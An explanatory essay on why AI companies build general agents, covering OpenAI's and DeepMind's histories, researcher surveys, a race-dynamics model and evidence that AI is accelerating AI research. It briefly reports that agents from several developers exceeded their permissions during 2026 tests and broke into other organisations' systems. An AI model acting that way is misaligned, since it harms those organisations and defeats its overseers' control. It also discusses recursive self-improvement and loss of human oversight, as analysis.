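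Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A system that is perfect in the second and useless in the others scores 0.25. A mediocre system that earns 0.7 in all three scores about 0.61, so by this definition it is far more intelligent. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. But anyone who accepts the definition will value breadth over excellence at one job.

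Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also applies only to systems that act. AlphaFold does not pursue goals in an environment, so it would have no meaningful score, however useful it is to biologists. Most of the other possible reasons for building general agents favour either breadth or independence, but this definition included both, years before either was practical.

Not everyone who wanted general intelligence thought it had to be an agent. Everitt and colleagues mention that Drexler and other researchers criticised the assumption that an AGI would be a rational agent.

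Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, one of many groups trying to build AGI. In 2017 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, counted 45 such projects around the world, most of which have had little influence since. Many groups evidently held the ideal, so it can't by itself explain why a few came to dominate the industry.

### OpenAI's founding aims

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no product and no plan to sell one. It would advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI said in its announcement that AI systems had impressive but narrow abilities, and that they might eventually match people on virtually every intellectual task. Its backers pledged $1 billion, although OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

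In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that used the term AGI and made building it the organisation's direct aim. OpenAI also said in it that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build a beneficial AGI. A company interested only in revenue would be unlikely to count a competitor's success as its own. But the charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", which is a more natural standard for a business than for a laboratory. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that this definition reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

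Founding statements are easy to make, so OpenAI's early decisions are better evidence of its aims. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs, which it described as a way to measure and train general intelligence. An AI agent would see the screen as a person does and use a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agents of the time were far too poor at this for anyone to sell them, and OpenAI soon abandoned the project. It didn't offer the public an agent that could use a web browser in this way until January 2025, about eight years after it had first tried to build a general agent.

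A shared ideal also helped OpenAI to hire. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times what he considered his market value. But OpenAI did pay some people extremely well. Its tax filings show that Ilya Sutskever, its research director, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. The ideal probably had a more lasting effect by influencing who applied. A laboratory that recruits people who want to build AGI will have trouble switching to specialised tools, such as crop forecasting, because many of them would leave.

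Developers also used computing on projects without a market. Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. The training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day. This was more than three times the maximum that GraphCast's training could have used, and the only result was a program that could beat the world champions at one game.

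OpenAI Five was a specialised system, but OpenAI wanted generality and was interested in the training method. It used the same reinforcement learning software to teach a robot hand to manipulate objects, and it wanted to know how far such a method could go with more computing power. The ideal of general intelligence thus influenced which methods OpenAI considered worth funding, even when the resulting system had only one use.

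### The early language models

OpenAI's language models started as a much smaller effort.

| Model | Announced | Training text | Parameters | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review model | April 2017 | 82 million Amazon reviews | Not comparable | None |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | About 7,000 unpublished books | 117 million | None |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 million web pages | 1.5 billion | None |
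| GPT-3 | May 2020 | About 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | 175 billion | Access for other companies' software, from June 2020 |

In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training reviews had no labels marking them as favourable or unfavourable. This was a hint that a model could learn useful abilities just from training to predict text.

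OpenAI trained GPT-1 on books and then fine-tuned it for 12 language tasks. It beat the best previous results on nine of them. A company could have made products this way. Google published BERT, which used a similar two-stage approach, in October 2018 and was using it to improve its search engine a year later.

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 was less commercial. It tested the model on tasks without any fine-tuning, to see what it had learned from web pages alone. The results were interesting but mostly useless. When GPT-2 summarised news articles, it scored barely better than a method that picked three sentences at random, and it answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions on one test of factual knowledge. Anyone who wanted to sell summaries in 2019 would have trained a specialised model to write them. OpenAI also withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months because it was worried about misuse. This brought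 in no sales, although some critics considered it a publicity stunt.

OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, is harder to attribute to the ideal of general intelligence. By then the company had Microsoft's money, its own scaling formulas, promising results and a potential product, so almost any explanation for the decision is plausible.

OpenAI's use of computing also shows how uncertain the route to AGI was. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-1 took just under one petaflop/s-day and GPT-3 about 3,640. OpenAI Five took roughly 800 times as much as GPT-1, so in 2018 an outsider judging by computing would have guessed that OpenAI expected to reach AGI through games. OpenAI later disbanded its robotics team as well, which Zaremba attributed to a lack of data. The ideal of general intelligence explains why OpenAI funded several general methods with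 no product in sight, then chose among them by their results.

GPT-1 needed far less computing than AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast, so at first a few people could pursue the ideal of general intelligence on a hunch, using eight graphics chips for a month. The work became expensive only after the hunch had produced results.

### Gebru and Torres on the movements behind AGI

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper that tried to explain the ideal's origins. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. They include transhumanism, which hopes to enhance human beings through technology; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism, which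 gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their members' money and visions of utopia drive the race to build AGI.

AGI developers have personal and financial links to transhumanism, effective altruism and the field of AI safety. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel is a transhumanist. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. These networks took AGI seriously when most academics avoided the subject, so they probably helped the first AGI laboratories find money and recruits.

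Still, the links don't show that the movements caused the pursuit of AGI. The Dartmouth researchers had the same ambition in 1956 without any such links. The movements also produced many of AGI's fiercest opponents, including Yudkowsky, and Open Philanthropy made its grant to reduce the risks. As part of the deal, its head, Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AI five years earlier, joined OpenAI's board. A connection with eugenics also doesn't explain why a Chinese company would want AGI, which is DeepSeek's main goal, according to Science News. The movements may help to explain who founded and funded the first AGI companies, but they can't account for everyone who has adopted the goal since.

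Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI is bad engineering. In Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' summary, engineers test a system under its standard operating conditions, but a system meant to work in any environment has no standard conditions to test it under.

If a system passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.03 per cent of the time (3/10,000), but only on tasks like the ones in the tests. The people who tested AlphaFold 2 could choose proteins similar to those biologists would ask about, whereas nobody can choose 10,000 tasks that represent everything people might ask of a general agent.

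Customers can partly solve this problem by testing the agent on their own work. A bank that wants its invoices reconciled can try an agent on last year's invoices and limit it to that task. The bank then has a system with a defined scope, but it has had to define and test that scope itself. This is a good reason to be careful with general agents. It only rules out one motive for building them, since developers mainly concerned with predictable engineering would have chosen specialised tools.

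### The argument against AGI as the field's goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 16 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, want the field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. They don't think better definitions of AGI would be enough.

They also argue that people who say they want AGI don't agree on what they want. "General" can mean that a model performs many tasks, that developers could train it for any task, or that it copes with situations unlike those in its training data. A neural network design may be general because developers can train it on either weather or protein data, even though each trained model is specialised. People who use the word in different senses can seem to agree when they would build quite different things.

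They also warn of what they call "generality debt". It resembles technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody will have to fix later. A developer that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to tell whether it works. The bank with its invoices then has to make some of those decisions.

The most useful idea in "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" for explaining developers' choices is the "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that lacks enough scientific, engineering or social merit. The paper cites the argument that neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because suitable parallel-processing chips happened to be widely available. If so, the believers in general intelligence succeeded partly because others had already built the hardware they needed.

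Benchmarks can have a similar effect. Science News reports that OpenAI and other companies use tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, partly to guide model development. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system acquires new skills, but a high score attracts attention and money whatever it measures, so developers have a reason to pursue the score itself. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the third version of the test in the organisers' standard set-up, and the organisers said they were not claiming that the model was AGI. A laboratory can therefore pursue such scores for years without finding out whether it has reached its goal.

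Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing one general goal with many specific ones, chosen with more input from other disciplines and the people affected. They also suggest spreading computing more evenly among different goals. That would help some neglected research, but computing is not the main obstacle to building more systems like AlphaFold. The argument is stronger as advice to scientists than as a way to change what the largest developers build, because companies with paying customers would keep selling coding agents even if researchers dropped the term AGI.

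### The defenders' reply

Some people defend grand goals for what people achieve while pursuing them. Ahuja opens his essay by quoting two biologists on how "put-a-man-on-the-moon" goals force scientists to solve problems they would never otherwise have met. AI researchers built a great deal of useful technology while trying to understand intelligence, though they also built some without trying to understand it.

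One reason is that the laboratories were testing a scientific hypothesis. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that in 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques mattered much less than large amounts of computing and data, and a training objective that could use them. This led to a falsifiable prediction that larger models would gain abilities nobody had specifically trained them for.

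GPT-3 supported the hypothesis. With a few examples in the prompt, the largest version solved every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's tests and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Later models have produced far more impressive results in mathematics and programming, and people who dismissed the hypothesis as a fantasy in 2018 were wrong about much of what followed.

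The success of general methods is a good argument for them, but the ideal of general intelligence still helps explain why developers pursued them. The people who paid to test these methods, before there was evidence that they worked, already wanted general intelligence. The results then gave everyone else a technical reason to copy them. The methods have also succeeded more in language and code than in the physical sciences.

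The defenders also have the advantage of hindsight. Goertzel, Lenat and the designers of Universe wanted general intelligence just as much, but their methods didn't achieve it. For decades most of the field neglected neural networks, for reasons that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves consider mistaken. They see this neglect as a warning against backing a single approach, but it is also a fair argument for letting a few stubborn people pursue an unpopular one.

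### What AI researchers want

A survey for AAAI's 2025 report suggests that not everyone in the field shares the ideal. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a brief post about the results, reports that 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67 per cent were mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research.

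These alternatives don't exclude each other. Someone who wants AGI very much may also want its benefits to outweigh its risks, and hardly anyone would choose an unacceptable balance, so the result is weak evidence of opposition to AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most respondents did not support halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, for example, so the people who answered on AGI may not represent all 475.

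Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* says that 76 per cent of the researchers surveyed considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The survey came before the olympiad gold medals of 2025 and the unit distance proof of 2026, so some of them may have changed their minds. But at the time, the largest developers were betting on an approach that most of these researchers doubted.

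O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London carried out the largest survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, to find out whether technology companies' priorities matched researchers' opinions. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), came out in March 2026, but the answers date from summer 2024, according to the team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing the same survey, reports that 51 per cent thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 per cent disagreed. While 29 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, four in ten did not. Many researchers thus seem to expect AGI without being in a hurry to reach it.

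In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked researchers when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. He found little agreement within or between groups of researchers. Only 111 of the 1,090 people he contacted answered, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

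Field also found that people who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to think of future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own. Those who expected AI to behave like an agent generally preferred to wait. Researchers can therefore support AGI without supporting general agents, and some of the most eager may imagine something closer to Karnofsky's adviser.

None of these surveys suggests that most researchers share the ideal in the form that the largest companies have adopted. *New Survey*, for which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues questioned experts about AGI safety in 2023, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. Other companies have since announced the same goal, but opinion is divided even inside the industry. Two of the 16 researchers who argued against the goal in 2025 worked at Google. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca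 Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president during its survey, told Brodsky that if AGI implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead.

Even if only a quarter of AI researchers want to pursue AGI directly, companies still have plenty of people to hire. Few universities can afford the computing needed to train a leading model, which is one reason why, as AAAI notes, more and more researchers work for companies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that industry's computing gives its researchers an advantage in setting the field's goals. A researcher who would rather work on something more specific may still end up improving a general model, because the companies building those models have the jobs and the chips.

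## Rivalry between developers and the use of AI to build AI

Many AI researchers are in no hurry to reach AGI. By autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all backed a slowdown, but their companies kept building more capable general agents. Rivalry may explain this, because a company can want the whole industry to slow down and still expect to lose if it slows down alone.

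### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two companies must each choose between building general agents as fast as possible and taking a slower path, such as selling advisers and specialised tools until they know how to keep agents under control. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each company values the four possible outcomes.

| | B takes the slower path | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
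| **A takes the slower path** | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 2, B: 10 |
| **A goes fast** | A: 10, B: 2 | A: 5, B: 5 |

Both companies would rather get 8 each than 5 each. But if B goes slow, A gets 10 by going fast and only 8 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 5 by going fast and only 2 by going slow. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

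This result depends on several assumptions. One is that each company gains more from going fast alone than from sharing the slower path. If customers or regulators would punish a company that raced alone, so that its position was worth 7 instead of 10, each company would go slowly as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

Racing must also be better than being left behind. If a company thought a race was dangerous enough to value it at only 1, it would do better to hold back and be left behind, which is worth 2. So a company that calls the race dangerous but keeps racing has to explain why its own withdrawal wouldn't help.

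Anthropic cited competition in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Giving up a public promise that had distinguished Anthropic from its competitors is better evidence of competitive pressure than a general remark about competition, although a company that simply wanted more revenue could have given the same explanation.

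The companies must also be unable to make a deal and enforce it. In the table they choose once, but real companies choose repeatedly and can threaten to speed up if a rival does. Suppose they choose every quarter, value each quarter 20 per cent less than the one before, and go fast for good once they catch the other cheating. A cheat gets 10 a quarter for the *k* quarters before its rival notices, and 5 after that. Keeping to the slower path is at least as good if

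8 ≥ 10 × (1 − 0.8^*k*) + 5 × 0.8^*k*, or 0.8^*k* ≥ 0.4.

This holds for up to four quarters, so the deal survives if each company would notice cheating within a year but collapses if noticing takes 15 months. Outside evaluators could make such a deal more stable by shortening that delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also improve companies' behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby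 draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety.

Two companies making protein models could face the same incentives, so rivalry can explain why a company keeps going, but it doesn't alone explain why companies are racing to build general agents. One possible reason is that a general agent can help its maker win the race.

### Agents that work on their successors

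A coding agent can work on its own successor, because much of building a language model is writing code, running trial versions and finding out why some of them failed. A protein model, though useful to a biologist, can't write the training program for a better protein model. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems design and build their own successors without people, and each is better at doing so than the last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that stage "closing the loop" and places it at an unknown date in the future.

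Even partly automating AI development could change which company is ahead. Suppose two companies have equally good models, but one's agents help it progress 1.9 times as fast as the other. After a year it is about 11 months ahead. Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes him at length. If every company has the same help, none gains on the others, but any company that gave it up would risk falling behind.

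Self-improvement also makes deals harder to keep. If a year of undetected cheating gave one company a permanent lead, its rivals' threat to speed up afterwards would no longer deter it from cheating.

Using AI to build AI gives developers a stronger reason to make agents than to make them general-purpose, since a system that could only write code and run machine-learning experiments would serve the purpose. In practice, though, the best coding systems started as general language models, and AI research also involves reading papers, planning and interpreting ambiguous results. A specialised model can help with part of the work, such as arranging the circuits on a chip, but a person then has to take over.

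Developers seem to have hoped that AI would help build better AI before they could test the idea, since OpenAI and Anthropic chose general language models when those models could barely program. However, TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that believes this has a reason to race even if its current models don't help it build new ones.

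### How much AI speeds up AI research

Claude now writes the great majority of Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026 the company's developers produced on average eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In late 2025 Claude's code was also somewhat worse than code written by people.

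Outsiders were sceptical of such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said the report's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and because people find it difficult to estimate their own productivity accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

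From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make that year's progress.

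METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Individual gains that large needn't make the whole company 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the total speed-up would be only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8. A company that has automated its programming therefore has a growing incentive to automate choosing experiments and interpreting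 results, tasks that require broader and more independent systems.

So far, Anthropic's researchers have used the models mainly as assistants. Staff told METR that AI rarely made fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this might soon become more common. Most of the measured benefit therefore came while people were still in charge, so it is not evidence that a developer has to remove people to keep up with rivals.

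METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. However, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers are unlikely to have merely found what they were looking for.

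Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is much harder to see without the unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Competitors that have to judge each other by released products may therefore notice a change of pace late, and a deal to go slowly breaks down when that happens.

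Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His explanation suggests that Anthropic regards its methods of using AI for research as an advantage over its rivals.

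Nobody has published a comparable outside check of developers other than Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Both companies are describing their own work, but their claims suggest that Anthropic is not alone in pursuing the use of AI to build AI.

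### The threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had to describe these plans to investors when it prepared to sell shares. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, interprets its core business plan as closing the loop on AI self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is his paraphrase, and prospectuses routinely list everything that might hurt a company. But if he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it needs self-improvement to stay competitive, which directly links its pursuit of general agents to rivalry.

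The same prospectus describes self-improvement as a danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports its warnings that a model could pass hard-to-find flaws on to its successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

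Anthropic's safety policy requires extra safeguards once staff see, or expect to see, AI double the baseline rate of progress. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic said it might soon reach this threshold but had not identified any current model that exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. METR published its report three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, said that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

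By the next amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic was treating the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. The threshold concerns the speed of progress, which a company can double while people still make the main decisions, so reaching it doesn't mean that Claude can build its successor alone. Anthropic had said a week earlier that it did not expect to be able to let Claude do so safely without meaningful human oversight.

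### China and the United States

Governments could in principle resolve the companies' dilemma by imposing the same limits on all of them, but governments have rivals too. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

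China had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's plan would not treat the two countries equally. He wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. In the payoff table, both sides get 8 if they go slowly. But a country that expects going slowly to preserve its opponent's lead would value that outcome at much less than 8, and might prefer to race.

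The two governments' programmes are less focused on AGI than this rivalry suggests. China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets targets for the use of AI in fields such as science, industry, consumer products and public administration, but none for reaching AGI. The policy favours applications, but these need not be specialised tools. One target is for smart devices, agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A factory or city office can help meet it by using an agent built on a general model.

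National policy also does not determine what Chinese companies build. DeepSeek aims for AGI, and in 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote "general artificial intelligence", a translation of a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

The United States is supporting both specialised models and agents through one programme, the Genesis Mission. Trump signed an executive order for it in November 2025, putting the Department of Energy in charge of building a shared computing platform for science. The order calls for models specialised in particular scientific fields, trained partly on the government's large research datasets. It also calls for agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate laboratory work. For example, a specialised model would predict how a material behaves, and an agent would decide which material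 to try next.

Specialised models suit a government that, like the public weather agencies, already owns much of the data and doesn't have to sell the results. The push towards general agents is therefore not universal, and is strongest among the companies competing to build the leading models. These include Chinese companies, although their government has emphasised applications.

### The calls to slow down

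In 2026, agents from several developers exceeded their permissions during tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Employees of AI companies issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei (2026) linked to its website in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with China. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

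Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of agents. He believes that studying today's models for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his second essay he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

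Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the September proposal. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with a slowdown; his company sells the chips and so has a commercial interest in avoiding one. The payoff table assumes that every participant prefers the slower path, but some evidently don't.

OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems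 in its internal systems. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

These steps count against the simplest version of the rivalry argument, in which nobody slows down alone, but they were limited. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company with popular products can probably survive a six-week delay even if its rivals don't slow down.

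Anthropic will now wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long, as one would expect from a company that wants a slower race but is afraid of falling behind.

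The length of the wait matters because models follow one another so quickly. METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, roughly one every month or two. After a 14-day wait, a new model could still help with much of the work on the next one, but after a 90-day wait, its successor might already have finished training.

None of these measures would move much effort to specialised tools. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Together they are a few per cent of its roughly 5,300 employees, and they are working to make general agents safer rather than building specialised tools such as protein models. Amodei's reasons for continuing development also depend on general AI. He entered the field in 2014 because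 he thought AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up biomedical research, and he includes the medical benefits among his reasons for rejecting a pause.

If the law made developers wait before using a new general agent to improve its successor, one advantage of such agents would shrink. Developers could still sell the agent's work to banks and software companies during the wait, so they would have little reason to switch to specialised tools such as weather models.

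The rules Amodei proposes would apply to companies at or near the frontier. A small company that builds a model for one scientific task would probably be exempt, which might make specialised work slightly more attractive to new firms. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that such rules would let established developers shut out competitors, because only they can afford the lawyers. If he is right, fewer companies would build general agents, but the richest would still build them. Aguirre's proposed cap on computing power and strict liability for systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent would go further, because they would make general agents themselves less profitable.

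## Google DeepMind, which built both kinds of system

Google DeepMind had enough talent and money to build either specialised tools or general agents, and it built both, so its decisions help test the possible causes. For its first twelve years, nearly all of its famous systems did one job each. General-purpose models became its main work in 2023 and coding agents became a priority in 2026, each after a competitor's success.

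### Specialised systems from a laboratory that wanted general intelligence

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In an article from the University of Cambridge, he describes its original mission as solving artificial intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 for around $650 million, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. Fortune reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Meta. Cleo Abram, a video journalist who interviewed him in April 2026, says he chose Google because it promised to let DeepMind concentrate on science.

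In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis explains that DeepMind started with games because they were an efficient way to develop and test algorithms. He wanted those algorithms to work on many problems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had disappointed him because it couldn't even play noughts and crosses. In his view, the machine only carried out the solution that its programmers and the grandmasters had found.

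AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, came closer to what he wanted. It began with the rules of a game and made random moves. It played about 100,000 games against itself, trained a new version on the results, and repeated the process. After 16 or 17 rounds it was better than the world champion. Hassabis told Abram that he once watched this happen with chess in a single day, and that at lunchtime he could still just about compete with the program. The same method worked for chess and Go, but each trained network played only one game.

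AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 persuaded Hassabis that DeepMind was ready for scientific problems. Protein folding had interested him since he was a student in the 1990s, and DeepMind began work on AlphaFold soon after the match. He says that building systems like AlphaFold had always been the goal.

This complicates the claim that developers build general products because they aspire to general intelligence. DeepMind's founders had that aspiration as much as OpenAI's did, yet their greatest success was a tool that predicts the shapes of proteins. The aspiration explains why they looked for learning methods that would apply to many problems, but they could still use those methods on one problem at a time.

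In 2021 DeepMind had to decide how to share AlphaFold 2. Protein researchers had traditionally set up a server to which other scientists sent their sequences. During a meeting about this, Hassabis realised that it might be less work to predict the structures of all known proteins in advance. There were about 200 million, and at ten seconds each they would take about 64 machines a year. DeepMind made the predictions and gave them away, so it could no longer hope to charge scientists for each one.

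Pressure from customers and investors explains very little of this. The decision caused friction inside Google because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. DeepMind did care about money, since it also spun out Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs. But scientific ambition best explains AlphaFold itself, and DeepMind's parent company could afford to fund it.

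### The merger after ChatGPT

Google was well placed to release something like ChatGPT first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and DeepMind was also experimenting with language models. Hassabis told Abram that people who build such systems are so aware of their flaws that nobody foresaw how many uses the public would find for them. He had also thought that handling language and abstract ideas might take one to three more breakthroughs.

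In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. Later that year, he told TIME that the merger let the researchers go faster and coordinate better. The combined laboratory developed Gemini, which Google now uses in its chatbot and search engine.

Rivalry best explains the timing of this merger. Google already had the technology, the money and many researchers who wanted to build general intelligence, but none of these had led it to reorganise.

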